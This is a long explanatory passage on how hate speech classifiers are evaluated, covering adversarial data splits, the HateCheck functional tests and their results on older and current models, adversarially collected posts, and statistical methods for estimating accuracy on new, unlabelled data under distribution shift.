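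The thesis reports a correlation of 0.69 between performance on HateXplain and the difference in the mix of Twitter and Gab posts between the two parts of the split, but the paper reports 0.05. The website could plausibly matter, because it is linked to the label and the models could recognise it from differences in style. By Mathew and colleagues' counts, 88% of the hateful posts came from Gab and 74% of the normal ones from Twitter. Labelling every Gab post hateful and every Twitter post normal would be right 57% of the time, compared with 68% for BERT. In one of HateBERT's splits, 75% of the test posts came from Gab, compared with 54% of the labelled dataset. Since the class shares were fixed, the link between website and label must have been different in that test set.

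### Hard posts or missing training data

A low score on Closest-Split has two possible causes. The training set may contain few posts similar to the test posts, as would happen with a new topic. Or the split may have selected test posts that the models would get wrong after any split, because the posts are ambiguous, mislabelled or difficult. Only the first would be a failure to generalise to unfamiliar data.

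The second cause is likely because the model that produces the split has already trained on the labels of all the posts it divides, including those that will form the test set. If hateful and harmless posts still lie close together in its representations after that training, the model could not easily separate them even with their labels.

Closest-Split also tends to choose such mixed regions, because it selects the solution that adds the fewest individual posts. Most clusters in the Reddit data consist largely of one class, so a test set made of neighbouring harmless clusters would need many hateful posts added individually. A region where the classes already mix in roughly the right proportions needs fewer additions. In the invented example, Closest-Split chose E and F, the two most mixed clusters. Any posts it does add individually are those nearest to the test region, and these posts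 may be far from the rest of their class.

The researchers' own plots fit this account. In a two-dimensional plot of RoBERTa's representations of HateXplain, offensive posts are mostly on the left, normal ones in the middle and hateful ones on the right. The test set is a mixed group between the normal and hateful regions. F1 on this set was 47.0% for hateful posts, 38.3% for normal ones and 11.9% for offensive ones. The test set had to contain the usual share of offensive posts, so it included ones that the model had placed far from most of the others. Züfle and colleagues suggest that the models fit the boundaries between classes too closely to the training data. But a model would also do badly on these posts if their labels were doubtful.

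The scores on the independent data allow a rough test of the two explanations. For the three models with usable figures, accuracy averaged 65.8% on random splits and 30.6% on Closest-Split. The independent data is a random sample, so about a tenth of it should resemble the posts that Closest-Split withheld. Suppose that the withheld posts were hard only because training lacked similar ones, and that a model trained on a random split would classify them as well as any others. Withholding them should then reduce accuracy on the independent data by

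0.10 × (65.8 − 30.6) ≈ 3.5 points

Accuracy did not fall on the independent data, where it was also 65.8%. That sample had roughly 1,900 posts, so a drop of 3.5 points would probably have been visible.

The validation scores also suggest that most of the drop on the test part comes from gathering hard posts in one place. Each model's validation set was taken from the training part. Across all four models, validation accuracy averaged 66.1% with random splits and 70.9% with Closest-Split. Removing a tenth of the posts, if accuracy on that tenth is only 30%, would raise the average on the rest from 66.1% to about 70.1%. A direct check would be to score the same test posts with models trained on random splits that leave those posts out but keep similar ones.

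Some of these posts may have no clear label. Krippendorff's alpha is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree. Mathew and colleagues report an alpha of 0.46 for HateXplain, and *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports 0.42. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that the three annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A BERT model was right on 80% of the test posts the annotators agreed on, but only 58% of the others. The annotators disagreed most often about posts in the offensive class (68%), which also had the lowest F1 in RoBERTa's split.

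But disagreement between annotators cannot by itself explain the Closest-Split scores. Even a test part made up entirely of disputed posts should give an accuracy of about 58%, not 30%. The split must select specifically for posts whose majority label conflicts with the model's prediction. Some of those labels may be wrong, and others may be correct labels that the models fail to predict. HateXplain includes every annotator's label, so researchers could count the disputed posts in a Closest-Split test part.

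This also complicates Züfle and colleagues' classification of the split as a covariate shift. A covariate shift changes only the texts, but here the labels influenced the positions of the posts, and the rule also uses the labels to fill each class. Two posts with nearly the same wording could end up in different parts of the split because their labels differ.

### A related method that searches for hard splits

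Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, had already shown that searching for a difficult split can find both real shortcuts and bad labels. Their method alternates between two models. A "Predictor" trains on the current training part and classifies the test part. A "Splitter" then learns to move correctly classified examples out of the test part and keep the misclassified ones. Like that of Züfle and colleagues, the method constrains the sizes of the parts and their class proportions.

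They applied it to MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. BERT's accuracy was 79.4% on a random split and 27.8% on the learned one. The split turned out to follow a known shortcut. Most pairs with negation words were contradictions in the training part, but most were not in the test part.

Bao and Barzilay also warn that the Splitter can produce a large drop by putting clean examples in the training set and mislabelled ones in the test set. The Splitter is then detecting label noise, and a developer who tries to raise the test score will make the model memorise errors. Closest-Split carries the same risk because, although it does not search for misclassified posts directly, its representations come from a model trained to predict the labels.

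### Use as a stress test

Züfle and colleagues advise against treating the splits as representative of performance "in the wild" and write that the splits "are likely to underestimate it". Results on independent data support this advice. The same BERT-base model scored 27.1% on Closest-Split and 64.8% on a random sample of the dataset, so the lower score applies to a small set of chosen posts.

F1 on a live feed could be even lower than the Closest-Split score. The Closest-Split test set has the same share of hateful posts as the full dataset, so the score does not reflect the precision lost when hate speech is rare. A developer therefore cannot assume that future performance will lie between the random-split and Closest-Split scores.

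Züfle and colleagues argue that the method reveals weaknesses that other splits miss. It needs no new labels, and it works on the many datasets that lack information about authors, dates or targets. Because it approximates a worst case, they hope that models that do better on it will also handle real changes in data better. They presented the work in December 2023 at the first workshop of GenBench, a project on testing how well language models generalise, and released two HateXplain splits through its shared benchmark. They built one from BERT's representations and the other from RoBERTa's, so each split probably disadvantages the model it was built from.

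Bao and Barzilay also used their learned splits to train more robust models, which had not yet been tried with Closest-Split. They used each split to define groups of examples and trained a model to do well on its worst group. They then tested the model on groups defined by known shortcuts, such as negation words in MNLI. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 60.4% to 72.1%, while average accuracy fell from 81.9% to 78.7%. On a set of face photographs labelled by hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.1% to 83.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 87.2%. Hard splits can therefore help make models more robust when the difficulty comes from a shortcut. It is not known whether Closest-Split would do the same for hate speech.

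In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) cite the method among tests that use harder splits "without a clear measure of the distribution shift". They instead generated test posts that differ from the training data in known ways, for example by attacking groups that never appear in it. Failures on these posts are easier to interpret than failures on a cluster of posts whose common feature is unknown.

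Other researchers have split data by representations that do not depend on the task's labels. *Bridging Domain Gaps for Fine-Grained Moth Classification* (2025) clusters the pictures of each species separately, using representations from an image network trained on general photographs. It then puts randomly chosen clusters in the test set, which keeps similar pictures together without favouring mislabelled ones for testing. *Not All Splits Are Equal* (2025) compares several splits for predicting the attributes of things in different categories. Splitting by clusters of representations made the models rely less on category membership than a random split did, and it lowered their scores less than holding out whole categories. For hate speech, such a split may be of little use as a stress test, since most of the Reddit splits made without fine-tuning were about as easy as random ones.

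## Hand-written and adversarial test cases

The posts in a Closest-Split test set share no known feature, so a low score on them gives a developer little idea of what to fix. Researchers can also choose a feature first and write posts that contain it.

### Functional tests

A functional test is a set of short cases that check one ability, each with a label that few people would dispute. For hate speech, one ability is recognising that "No [group] deserves to die" is harmless, even though it mentions a group and death. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers compare a program's outputs with the expected ones without looking at its code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this approach to language models with a method called CheckList.

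CheckList includes three types of test. A minimum functionality test consists of simple cases with known labels. An invariance test changes an irrelevant detail in a text, such as a place name, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. Invariance and directional tests can use unlabelled posts because they compare two predictions.

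### Building HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known set of functional tests for hate speech detection. To choose what to test, Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. One interviewee complained that moderation systems flag people who quote hate speech to call it out. The researchers listed 59 candidate functions and kept 29, dropping those that need context beyond a single English text and those, such as humour, without broad agreement on the right label.

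Eighteen functions cover hateful posts, including threats, slurs and altered spellings. The other 11 cover harmless posts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" as a contrast to "I hate immigrants". A program that flagged every mention of a group would catch most of the hateful posts but would also wrongly flag many of the harmless ones.

Most cases come from templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]", which the researchers filled in with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They generated 3,495 cases from 460 templates and wrote another 406 individually. Five trained annotators then labelled each case. For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these and all other cases from the same templates, 173 in total. That left 3,728 cases, of which 69% are hateful.

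### Failures of earlier models

Röttger and colleagues tested two commercial systems, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two BERT models, one trained on the Davidson data and one on the Founta data. BERT was then close to the state of the art in detecting abuse, and the two BERT models had macro F1 scores of 70.8% and 70.3% on held-out tweets. The table gives accuracy on some of the functions.

| Function | Correct label | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective |
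|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong negative emotion about a group | Hateful | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% |
| Direct threat | Hateful | 87.2% | 75.9% | 100.0% |
| Hate with spaces added between letters | Hateful | 43.9% | 37.6% | 74.0% |
| Negated hate | Not hateful | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Not hateful | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
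| Positive statement about a group | Not hateful | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| All cases | | 63.2% | 60.2% | 76.6% |

A model that flagged every case would be right 68.8% of the time, more often than either BERT model. SiftNinja flagged too few cases, catching only 9% of the hateful ones.

Perspective flagged almost every explicit expression of hatred, but it also flagged 96% of the contrasting sentences that negated hate. Its high scores therefore seem to come from flagging hostile words near the name of a group, whatever the sentence as a whole meant.

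The templates also let researchers compare a model's accuracy on sentences that differ only in the group mentioned. The BERT model trained on the Davidson data correctly classified 34.9% of the cases about women and 69% to 74% of those about each of the other groups. Ordinary test tweets could not isolate this difference, because tweets about different groups also differ in wording.

### Scores of current models

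Bowman (2021) warns in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers often cite the failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. The HateCheck results above are six years old, and Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Current language models do far better on HateCheck, even without training for the task. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) reports macro F1 scores of 97.6% for GPT-6 Sol and 97.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna. But the same models scored only 68% to 78% on two datasets of real posts. HateCheck has been public for years, so its cases may have been in the models' training data.

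*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four other current models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on hateful and harmless cases, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. But some of the old weaknesses remain in milder form. For example, MiniMax still flagged as hateful 27 of the 173 cases of counter-speech that quotes hate.

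Wang and Song also measured whether the models treat groups equally. For each hateful template, let e(t, g) be 1 if the model misses the version of template t about group g, and 0 otherwise. The excess error for a group is

excess(g) = average over t of [ e(t, g) − average of e(t, h) over the other six groups h ]

For women, the excess error was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 and 4.4 for DeepSeek. The models also gave a reason for each decision. In 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women, it described the statement as personal or denied that it targeted a group, but called the same sentence about another group an attack on a protected group. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt reduced Hy4's excess error only to 6.7 points, a change that was not statistically significant.

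Other errors depend on how hate is defined. All four models misclassified the same 26 cases, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of them, the target was an individual or a group that HateCheck does not treat as protected, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels these cases as not hateful, but the models classified them as hateful. A platform that bans all personal abuse would count the models' classifications as correct.

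Some models score poorly on these tests. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama-3 wrongly flagged 94% of counter-speech that quotes hate, and Mistral 77%. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages but left out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalents in most of those languages. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers Southeast Asian languages. In one set of its results, OpenAI's o3 recognised 98% of dehumanising statements but only 25% of hateful slurs. The slur scores are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that there were only eight such cases.

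### Posts written to fool a model

The authors of a fixed test suite have to guess where models will fail. In dynamic adversarial data collection, annotators search for failures by trial and error:

1. Researchers train a model on existing data.
2. Annotators write posts that they hope the model will misclassify, and the model's prediction appears after each attempt.
3. Other annotators check the labels.
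4. Researchers add the new posts to the training data, retrain the model and start another round.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) applied this approach to judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) applied it to hate speech, using 20 trained annotators over four rounds to collect 41,255 posts, 54% of them hateful.

Their first model was a RoBERTa trained on 468,928 posts from 11 existing datasets. From the second round on, annotators created half of the new posts by slightly editing another post to reverse its label, for example by replacing "black people" with "the local council". They made these edits without feedback from the model. In the third and fourth rounds, they based their posts on real hateful content from the internet but changed the text substantially.

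The error rate in the table is the share of a round's posts that the current model misclassified. The last column gives each model's macro F1 on the test posts from round 4.

| Round | Posts collected | Error rate | Macro F1 on round 4 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | 60.9% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 60.9% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 74.8% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 76.0% |

The error rate halved, but it depends on the annotators as well as the model. Vidgen and colleagues argue that the fall understates the models' improvement, because the annotators became more skilled. However, edited posts were included only after round 1. If they fooled the models less often than posts written with live feedback, adding them would account for part of the fall.

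Testing every model on the same posts removes this problem. On the round 4 posts, the second model did no better than the first, the third gained 14 points, and the fourth gained only about one more. This comparison may understate the fourth model's gain, because annotators wrote many of the posts to fool that model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found signs that such test sets are disproportionately hard for the model annotators were trying to fool.

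The first model, for example, had a macro F1 of 44.8% on the round 1 posts, which annotators wrote to fool it, but 66.1% on the round 3 posts, which they wrote to fool a later model. Neither number estimates its performance on ordinary posts. Bowman points out that anyone could build a test set on which a given model scores zero, as long as the model makes some errors. Vidgen and colleagues also kept the posts that failed to fool the model, so their test sets are less extreme.

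Adversarial test sets can also distort comparisons between models. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, note that a new model can top the ranking by making different errors from the model used to collect the test examples, even if it makes as many. The test set includes few examples of the new model's errors because nobody searched for them.

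Vidgen and colleagues also found that scores in round 2 were high when the same annotators had written the training and test posts, but dropped substantially when the researchers held out some annotators' work. They therefore took about half of each final test set from annotators who had written none of the training posts.

Vidgen and colleagues also tested their models on HateCheck, where accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the fourth. This check was not fully independent, because the two projects shared some authors and the round 2 annotators had worked from a list of known weaknesses similar to HateCheck's functions. Paschalides and colleagues later found that a small model trained on the Vidgen data had a macro F1 of 84.5% on HateCheck. They considered this the only favourable result among their cross-dataset tests of trained classifiers. The Vidgen data and HateCheck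 both consist of texts written to challenge classifiers.

### Pass rates and expected accuracy

A model's accuracy on a live feed depends on how often each kind of post occurs. Let p₁ to p₂₉ be the shares of posts in the feed that belong to HateCheck's 29 functions, and a₁ to a₂₉ the model's accuracy on them. If p₀ is the share that belongs to none of the functions, and a₀ the accuracy on those posts, then

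accuracy = p₀a₀ + p₁a₁ + … + p₂₉a₂₉

HateCheck gives rough estimates of a₁ to a₂₉ but no information about a₀ or any of the shares. Its overall score weights each function by the number of cases the researchers wrote for it. For example, counter-speech that quotes hate makes up 4.6% of the suite because they included 173 such cases.

Correcting for the prevalence of hate speech is not enough. Perspective was right on 89.5% of HateCheck's hateful cases and 48.2% of the harmless ones. With HateDay's prevalence of 0.7%, those rates would give

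0.007 × 89.5% + 0.993 × 48.2% ≈ 48.5%

and Perspective would flag about 52% of all tweets. That is implausible, because most harmless tweets look nothing like HateCheck's harmless cases, which the researchers wrote to resemble hate.

Even the score for a single function depends on the choice of cases. The BERT model trained on the Davidson data was right on 32 of the 81 cases with reclaimed slurs. It was wrong on all 47 cases involving three of the five slurs tested and right on every case involving one of the others, so a different mix of slurs could have given it a score anywhere from 0% to 100%.

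Hoeffding's inequality gives no margin of error here either, because the cases are not random draws from any feed. The 140 cases for strong negative emotion are also far from independent, since they are 20 sentences repeated for seven groups. Röttger and colleagues say that HateCheck has only "negative predictive power", meaning that a good score shows that a model lacks a particular weakness, not that the model is good in general. They recommend using it alongside held-out data from real posts.

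### Errors that overall scores hide

Functional tests are useful because they find errors too rare to affect an overall score. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 posts quote hate speech to oppose it. At the rate measured on HateCheck, Perspective would wrongly flag about eight of them. This would lower its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, but most people who posted such counter-speech would have their posts flagged.

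Held-out scores can be misleading even for common features such as negation. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa models trained to classify the sentiment of movie reviews. On held-out sentences containing a negation, the models' accuracies were 91.5% and 93.9%. The researchers also wrote sentences with the negation at the end, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." BERT failed on 84.8% of these and RoBERTa on 7.2%, although their held-out accuracies differed by only 2.4 percentage points.

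The method also helped Microsoft developers find errors in a commercial sentiment model that they had already tested extensively with their own benchmarks, including one for negation. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team. The team found many previously unknown bugs with about 20 new tests.

Developers may be tempted to train a model on the test cases it failed. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) examined the effects of such training by training BERT on the Davidson or Founta tweets and then on part of HateCheck. Accuracy improved on functions left out of this extra training, but not when they left out a whole class of related functions, such as all those involving negation. Macro F1 on held-out tweets from the original datasets fell significantly. For one hateful tweet containing a homophobic slur, the model's probability for the correct label dropped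 from 97.9% to 0.2%.

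## Estimating accuracy on new data without labels

Functional tests show how a model handles each kind of post, but not how often each kind occurs in a feed. A platform has millions of posts from its feed and the classifier's predictions for them, but not the correct labels. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from a labelled sample from P, the distribution behind the old dataset, and an unlabelled sample from Q, the distribution of new posts.

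### Why an assumption is necessary

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new posts compare a protected group to filth, and that the classifier flags all of them as breaking the rules. Those 100 predictions were right under Meta's rules before January 2025 but are wrong under the later rules, so the classifier's accuracy is 10 points lower under the later rules. The posts and predictions are the same in both cases, so no calculation from them alone can determine which accuracy is correct.

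Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that knowing P completely, and how often each text occurs in Q, is enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on Q only if those facts also determine Q(y|x), the probability of each label for a given text. Suppose two labelling rules fit everything known but differ on some texts in Q. A classifier that gives each of those texts the label that is less likely under the first rule than under the second has a higher error rate under the first rule, so the known facts are consistent with two different error rates. Estimating accuracy on Q therefore requires some assumption about how Q differs from P.

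The choice of assumption can change the answer a great deal. Take a program that flags a post if it contains a listed slur, and a labelled dataset of 1,000 posts:

| | Hateful | Not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a slur (flagged) | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No slur (not flagged) | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The program has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. On a new feed, it flags 5.5% of posts. Covariate shift and label shift then imply quite different things about that feed:

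| | If covariate shift | If label shift |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | 80% of posts with a slur are hateful, and 5% of the others | 80% of hateful posts contain a slur, and 5% of the others |
| Prevalence of hate | 9.1% | 0.7% |
| Precision | 80% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 94.2% | 94.9% |

The unlabelled posts fit both columns equally well. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves, in which any method that is right under covariate shift must be wrong under label shift.

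### Importance weighting

The covariate shift column is the simplest case of importance weighting, the reweighting by w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) described earlier. Posts with a slur make up 5.5% of the feed and 20% of the dataset, so their weight is 0.275. The other posts have a weight of about 1.18. The program is wrong on 20% of posts with a slur and 5% of the rest, which gives an estimated error of

0.055 × 20% + 0.945 × 5% ≈ 5.8%

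Real posts are harder to weight because hardly any text occurs twice. Garg and colleagues tested a version that sorts posts into ten bins by the classifier's confidence and compares the share of old posts in each bin with the share of new posts. This makes the weights easy to compute but adds the assumption that the error rate within each bin stays the same. In one of their simulations, the estimate depended heavily on how they chose the bins.

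Importance weighting cannot account for new topics that are absent from the labelled data, and it is unreliable when they are rare there. If a kind of post makes up 0.1% of the old data and 10% of the new, its weight is 100. A labelled sample of 2,000 would contain about two such posts, and those two would determine a tenth of the estimate. Even with perfect overlap, the method fails if the right labels have changed. Søgaard and colleagues doubt that covariate shift describes language data at all.

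### Correcting for label shift

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, start from the other assumption. If texts within each class stay the same in kind, so do the recall r and the false positive rate q. With a prevalence of π, the classifier flags this share of posts:

flag rate = πr + (1 − π)q

Solving for the prevalence gives

π = (flag rate − q) / (r − q)

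For the slur program, this gives (0.055 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 0.7%. Accuracy and precision then follow from π, r and q.

With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations whose solution is w = C⁻¹μ. Each entry of the matrix C is the share of labelled examples with a given predicted and true class, μ lists the share of new examples that the classifier assigns to each class, and w lists the factor by which each class's share has changed. The method works even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, as long as C has an inverse, which for two classes means that r and q must differ. Every class in the new data must also occur in the old data.

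When hate speech is rare, the estimate is unreliable because its numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the developer measured the 5% false positive rate on 2,000 harmless posts, the 95% margin of error is about 1 percentage point. If the true rate is 4%, the prevalence is about 2%. If it is 5.5%, the prevalence is zero, and at 6% the formula gives a negative number. Implied accuracy stays near 95% throughout, but precision could be anything from 0% to about 28%.

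Estimating the prevalence to within 0.1 points this way would require about 320,000 labelled harmless posts, even if recall were known exactly. Labelling about 25,000 random posts from the new feed would give the same margin without any assumption about the shift.

A poor classifier makes the problem worse. Lipton and colleagues proved a bound on the squared error of w that grows as the classifier separates the classes less well. In the two-class formula, r − q measures this separation. If it is 0.10 instead of 0.75, any error in the flag rate changes the estimated prevalence by 7.5 times as much.

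The assumption is doubtful for hate speech, because the false positive rate may be much lower on an ordinary feed than on a dataset built by keyword search. If the rate on the feed is 1%, a flag rate of 5.5% means a prevalence of 5.7%, about eight times the formula's estimate.

### Thresholded confidence

Most classifiers give a probability for each label, and the probability of the chosen label is the classifier's confidence. If a classifier's confidence matched how often it was right, its average confidence on new posts would estimate its accuracy on them. But neural networks are often overconfident, and adjusting their confidence on old data rarely fixes this on new data.

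Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which needs only a cut-off. On labelled data, the developer finds the threshold t for which

share of posts with confidence below t = error rate

The estimated error on new posts is the share of them with confidence below the same t. Here are ten invented posts from each source:

| Rank by confidence | Old posts: confidence | Old posts: prediction | New posts: confidence |
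|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Right | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.97 | Right | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.95 | Right | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.92 | Right | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.90 | Wrong | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.86 | Right | 0.76 |
| 7 | 0.81 | Right | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.74 | Right | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.66 | Wrong | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.55 | Wrong | 0.52 |

The classifier is wrong on three of the old posts, so ATC needs a threshold with three old posts below it, such as 0.78. Five of the new posts fall below 0.78, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 50%. Using average confidence on the new posts as the estimate would give 78.5%. A third method, difference of confidence, subtracts the drop in average confidence (from 83.5% to 78.5%) from the accuracy on the old posts, which gives 65%.

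With this threshold, ATC wrongly counts the classifier's answer on the fifth old post as correct and its answer on the eighth as incorrect, but the two errors cancel out. ATC works on new data if the classifier still makes as many high-confidence mistakes as it gives low-confidence correct answers. Garg and colleagues proved that this holds in a simple model with one reliable feature and one shortcut, however much the shortcut's reliability changes. But if the new data lacks the clearest examples of the reliable feature, ATC overestimates accuracy.

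Hate speech classifiers are known to make confident mistakes. The classifier that mistook a Hausa greeting for an antisemitic slur gave tweets containing the greeting very high scores, so ATC would have counted those predictions as correct.

### The linear relation between old and new accuracy

The next approach compares many models instead of examining one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained thousands of image classifiers, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on held-out data against its accuracy on data from a different source. On many pairs of datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a line:

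Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. The line accounted for more than 99% of the variation between models on several rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for 98% on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

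For one of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets, a is 0.842 and b is −0.216. A model with 90% accuracy on the old test set should then have about 81% on the new one, and a model with 95% should have about 88%. The held-out score is too high for both models, but it ranks the two correctly. Where such a line holds, choosing the model with the best held-out score is sound.

The relation between accuracy on old and new data does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found an exception in tissue images from different hospitals, where models with 95% accuracy on the old hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on a new one. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that the relation could even reverse on the same images. They retrained the last layer of ten existing networks for one to ten passes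 through the data. For most networks, longer training raised accuracy on the old hospitals and lowered it on the new one.

Teney and colleagues found that held-out accuracy and accuracy on new data were inversely related to some extent on four of five further datasets. One was Wild-Time arXiv, a text dataset that tests classifiers on scientific papers from later years. In each training run, they compared the version of the model with the best held-out score and the version with the best score on new data. These were different versions, and there was a clear trade-off between the two scores. They also cite published results on three benchmarks for judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task in which models are known to use shortcuts. On these benchmarks, the methods that did better on held-out data did worse on new data.

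Shortcuts can cause such a reversal, as cue B did in the earlier toy case. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to reverse the relation. Hate speech datasets contain many doubtful labels.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of how they selected models. Researchers who keep only models with near-maximal held-out scores, or who train every model for the same time, never see the models that give up some held-out accuracy for better results elsewhere. When Teney and colleagues restricted their own plot to models trained for ten passes, the inverse pattern disappeared. They do not know how common the pattern is.

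One hint of it in hate speech detection is RoBERTuito's lead over Perspective on Spanish academic data, which reversed on HateDay.

### Agreement between models

Finding the line normally takes labelled data from both sources. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate it without new labels. The agreement of two models is the share of examples on which they make the same prediction, which anyone can compute from unlabelled data. For neural networks, whenever accuracy on old and new data followed a line, agreement followed nearly the same line. Their method, ALine, uses this in three steps:

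1. Measure the agreement of many pairs of models on old data and on new data.
2. Fit a line to these pairs of numbers on the probit scale, which gives a and b.
3. If the fit is close, apply the same a and b to each model's accuracy on the old data.

Suppose that one pair of models agrees on 92% of old posts and 80% of new ones, and another pair on 84% and 70%. The line through these two points has a slope a of about 0.77 and an intercept b of about −0.24. A model that is 90% accurate on old posts then has an estimated accuracy of 77% on new ones. A real application would use many more pairs to fit the line and to check that the points fall close to one. The models can be saved copies of a single model from different stages of training.

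On eight image datasets where the linear relationship held, the estimates from a refined version of ALine were off by 0.3 to 3.9 points on average. On two where it did not hold, including the tissue images, the average error was about 5 points. A developer who sees a poor fit knows not to trust the estimate, and the other methods offer no such check. But the match between the two lines has only been observed, not proved. It did not hold for other kinds of model, such as random forests, and nearly all the evidence comes from images.

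When a class is rare, high agreement between classifiers provides little information about their recall or precision. Two hate speech classifiers that each flag 1% of a feed agree on at least 98% of posts, even if they never flag the same one.

### The Ben-David bound

Disagreement between models also appears in the best-known theoretical guarantee for changing distributions, which Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. Let H be the family of classifiers that a learning algorithm can choose from, and let D be the largest difference, over all pairs in H, between how often the pair disagrees on P and how often it disagrees on Q. Then for every classifier f in H,

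R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + D + λ

The last term, λ, is the lowest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) that any single classifier h in H can reach. To see why the bound holds, take that best classifier h. Whenever f is wrong on a new post, either h is wrong too or f and h disagree, so

R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(h) + Pr_Q( f ≠ h )

The disagreement on Q exceeds the disagreement on P by at most D. On P, f and h can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most R_P(f) + R_P(h). Adding these up gives the bound.

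In principle, developers can estimate R_P(f) from old labels and D from unlabelled posts. They cannot estimate λ, because it includes the error of h on Q, which requires labels from Q. Assuming that λ is small means assuming that one classifier could do well on both distributions. If a platform's rule change reverses the labels of 10% of posts and the texts stay the same, D is zero, but λ is at least 10%, because any classifier misclassifies each of those posts under either the old rules or the new ones.

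Even with a small λ, the bound is usually loose. A large neural network can represent classifiers that agree on nearly all old posts and disagree on nearly all new ones, which pushes D towards 1 and makes the bound useless. Miller and colleagues also point out that such bounds limit how far accuracy can move but do not predict the regular lines they observed.

### Tests on comments and reviews

Garg and colleagues' experiments included two text datasets. For CivilComments, they trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to detect toxic comments and estimated its accuracy on comments grouped by whether they mention each of eight identities, such as Muslim or female. For Amazon reviews, the model predicted star ratings, and the new data came from reviewers who were not in the training set. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points, after a standard adjustment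 of the model's confidence.

| Method | CivilComments | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| Average confidence | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| Difference of confidence | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Disagreement of two models | 16.7 | 17.9 |
| ATC | 7.1 | 1.6 |

The fourth method estimates two models' error directly from how often they disagree, without fitting a line. It did badly on both datasets, probably because two copies of DistilBERT trained on the same texts make many of the same mistakes.

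ATC was the most accurate, but labelling a few comments can match its average error of 7 points. If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is 80% to 90%, labelling 20 random comments from that group estimates it with an average error of 5 to 7 points. ATC is more useful on the Amazon reviews, where matching its 1.6-point error would take about 500 labelled reviews if the true accuracy were 70%.

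CivilComments is also a mild test. According to *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021), its creators randomly split the articles under which the comments appeared among the training, validation and test sets, so training and test comments come from the same period and platform. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that the identity groups in the test data also occur in the training data, so only the mix of groups changes. A new platform or topic could lead to larger errors.

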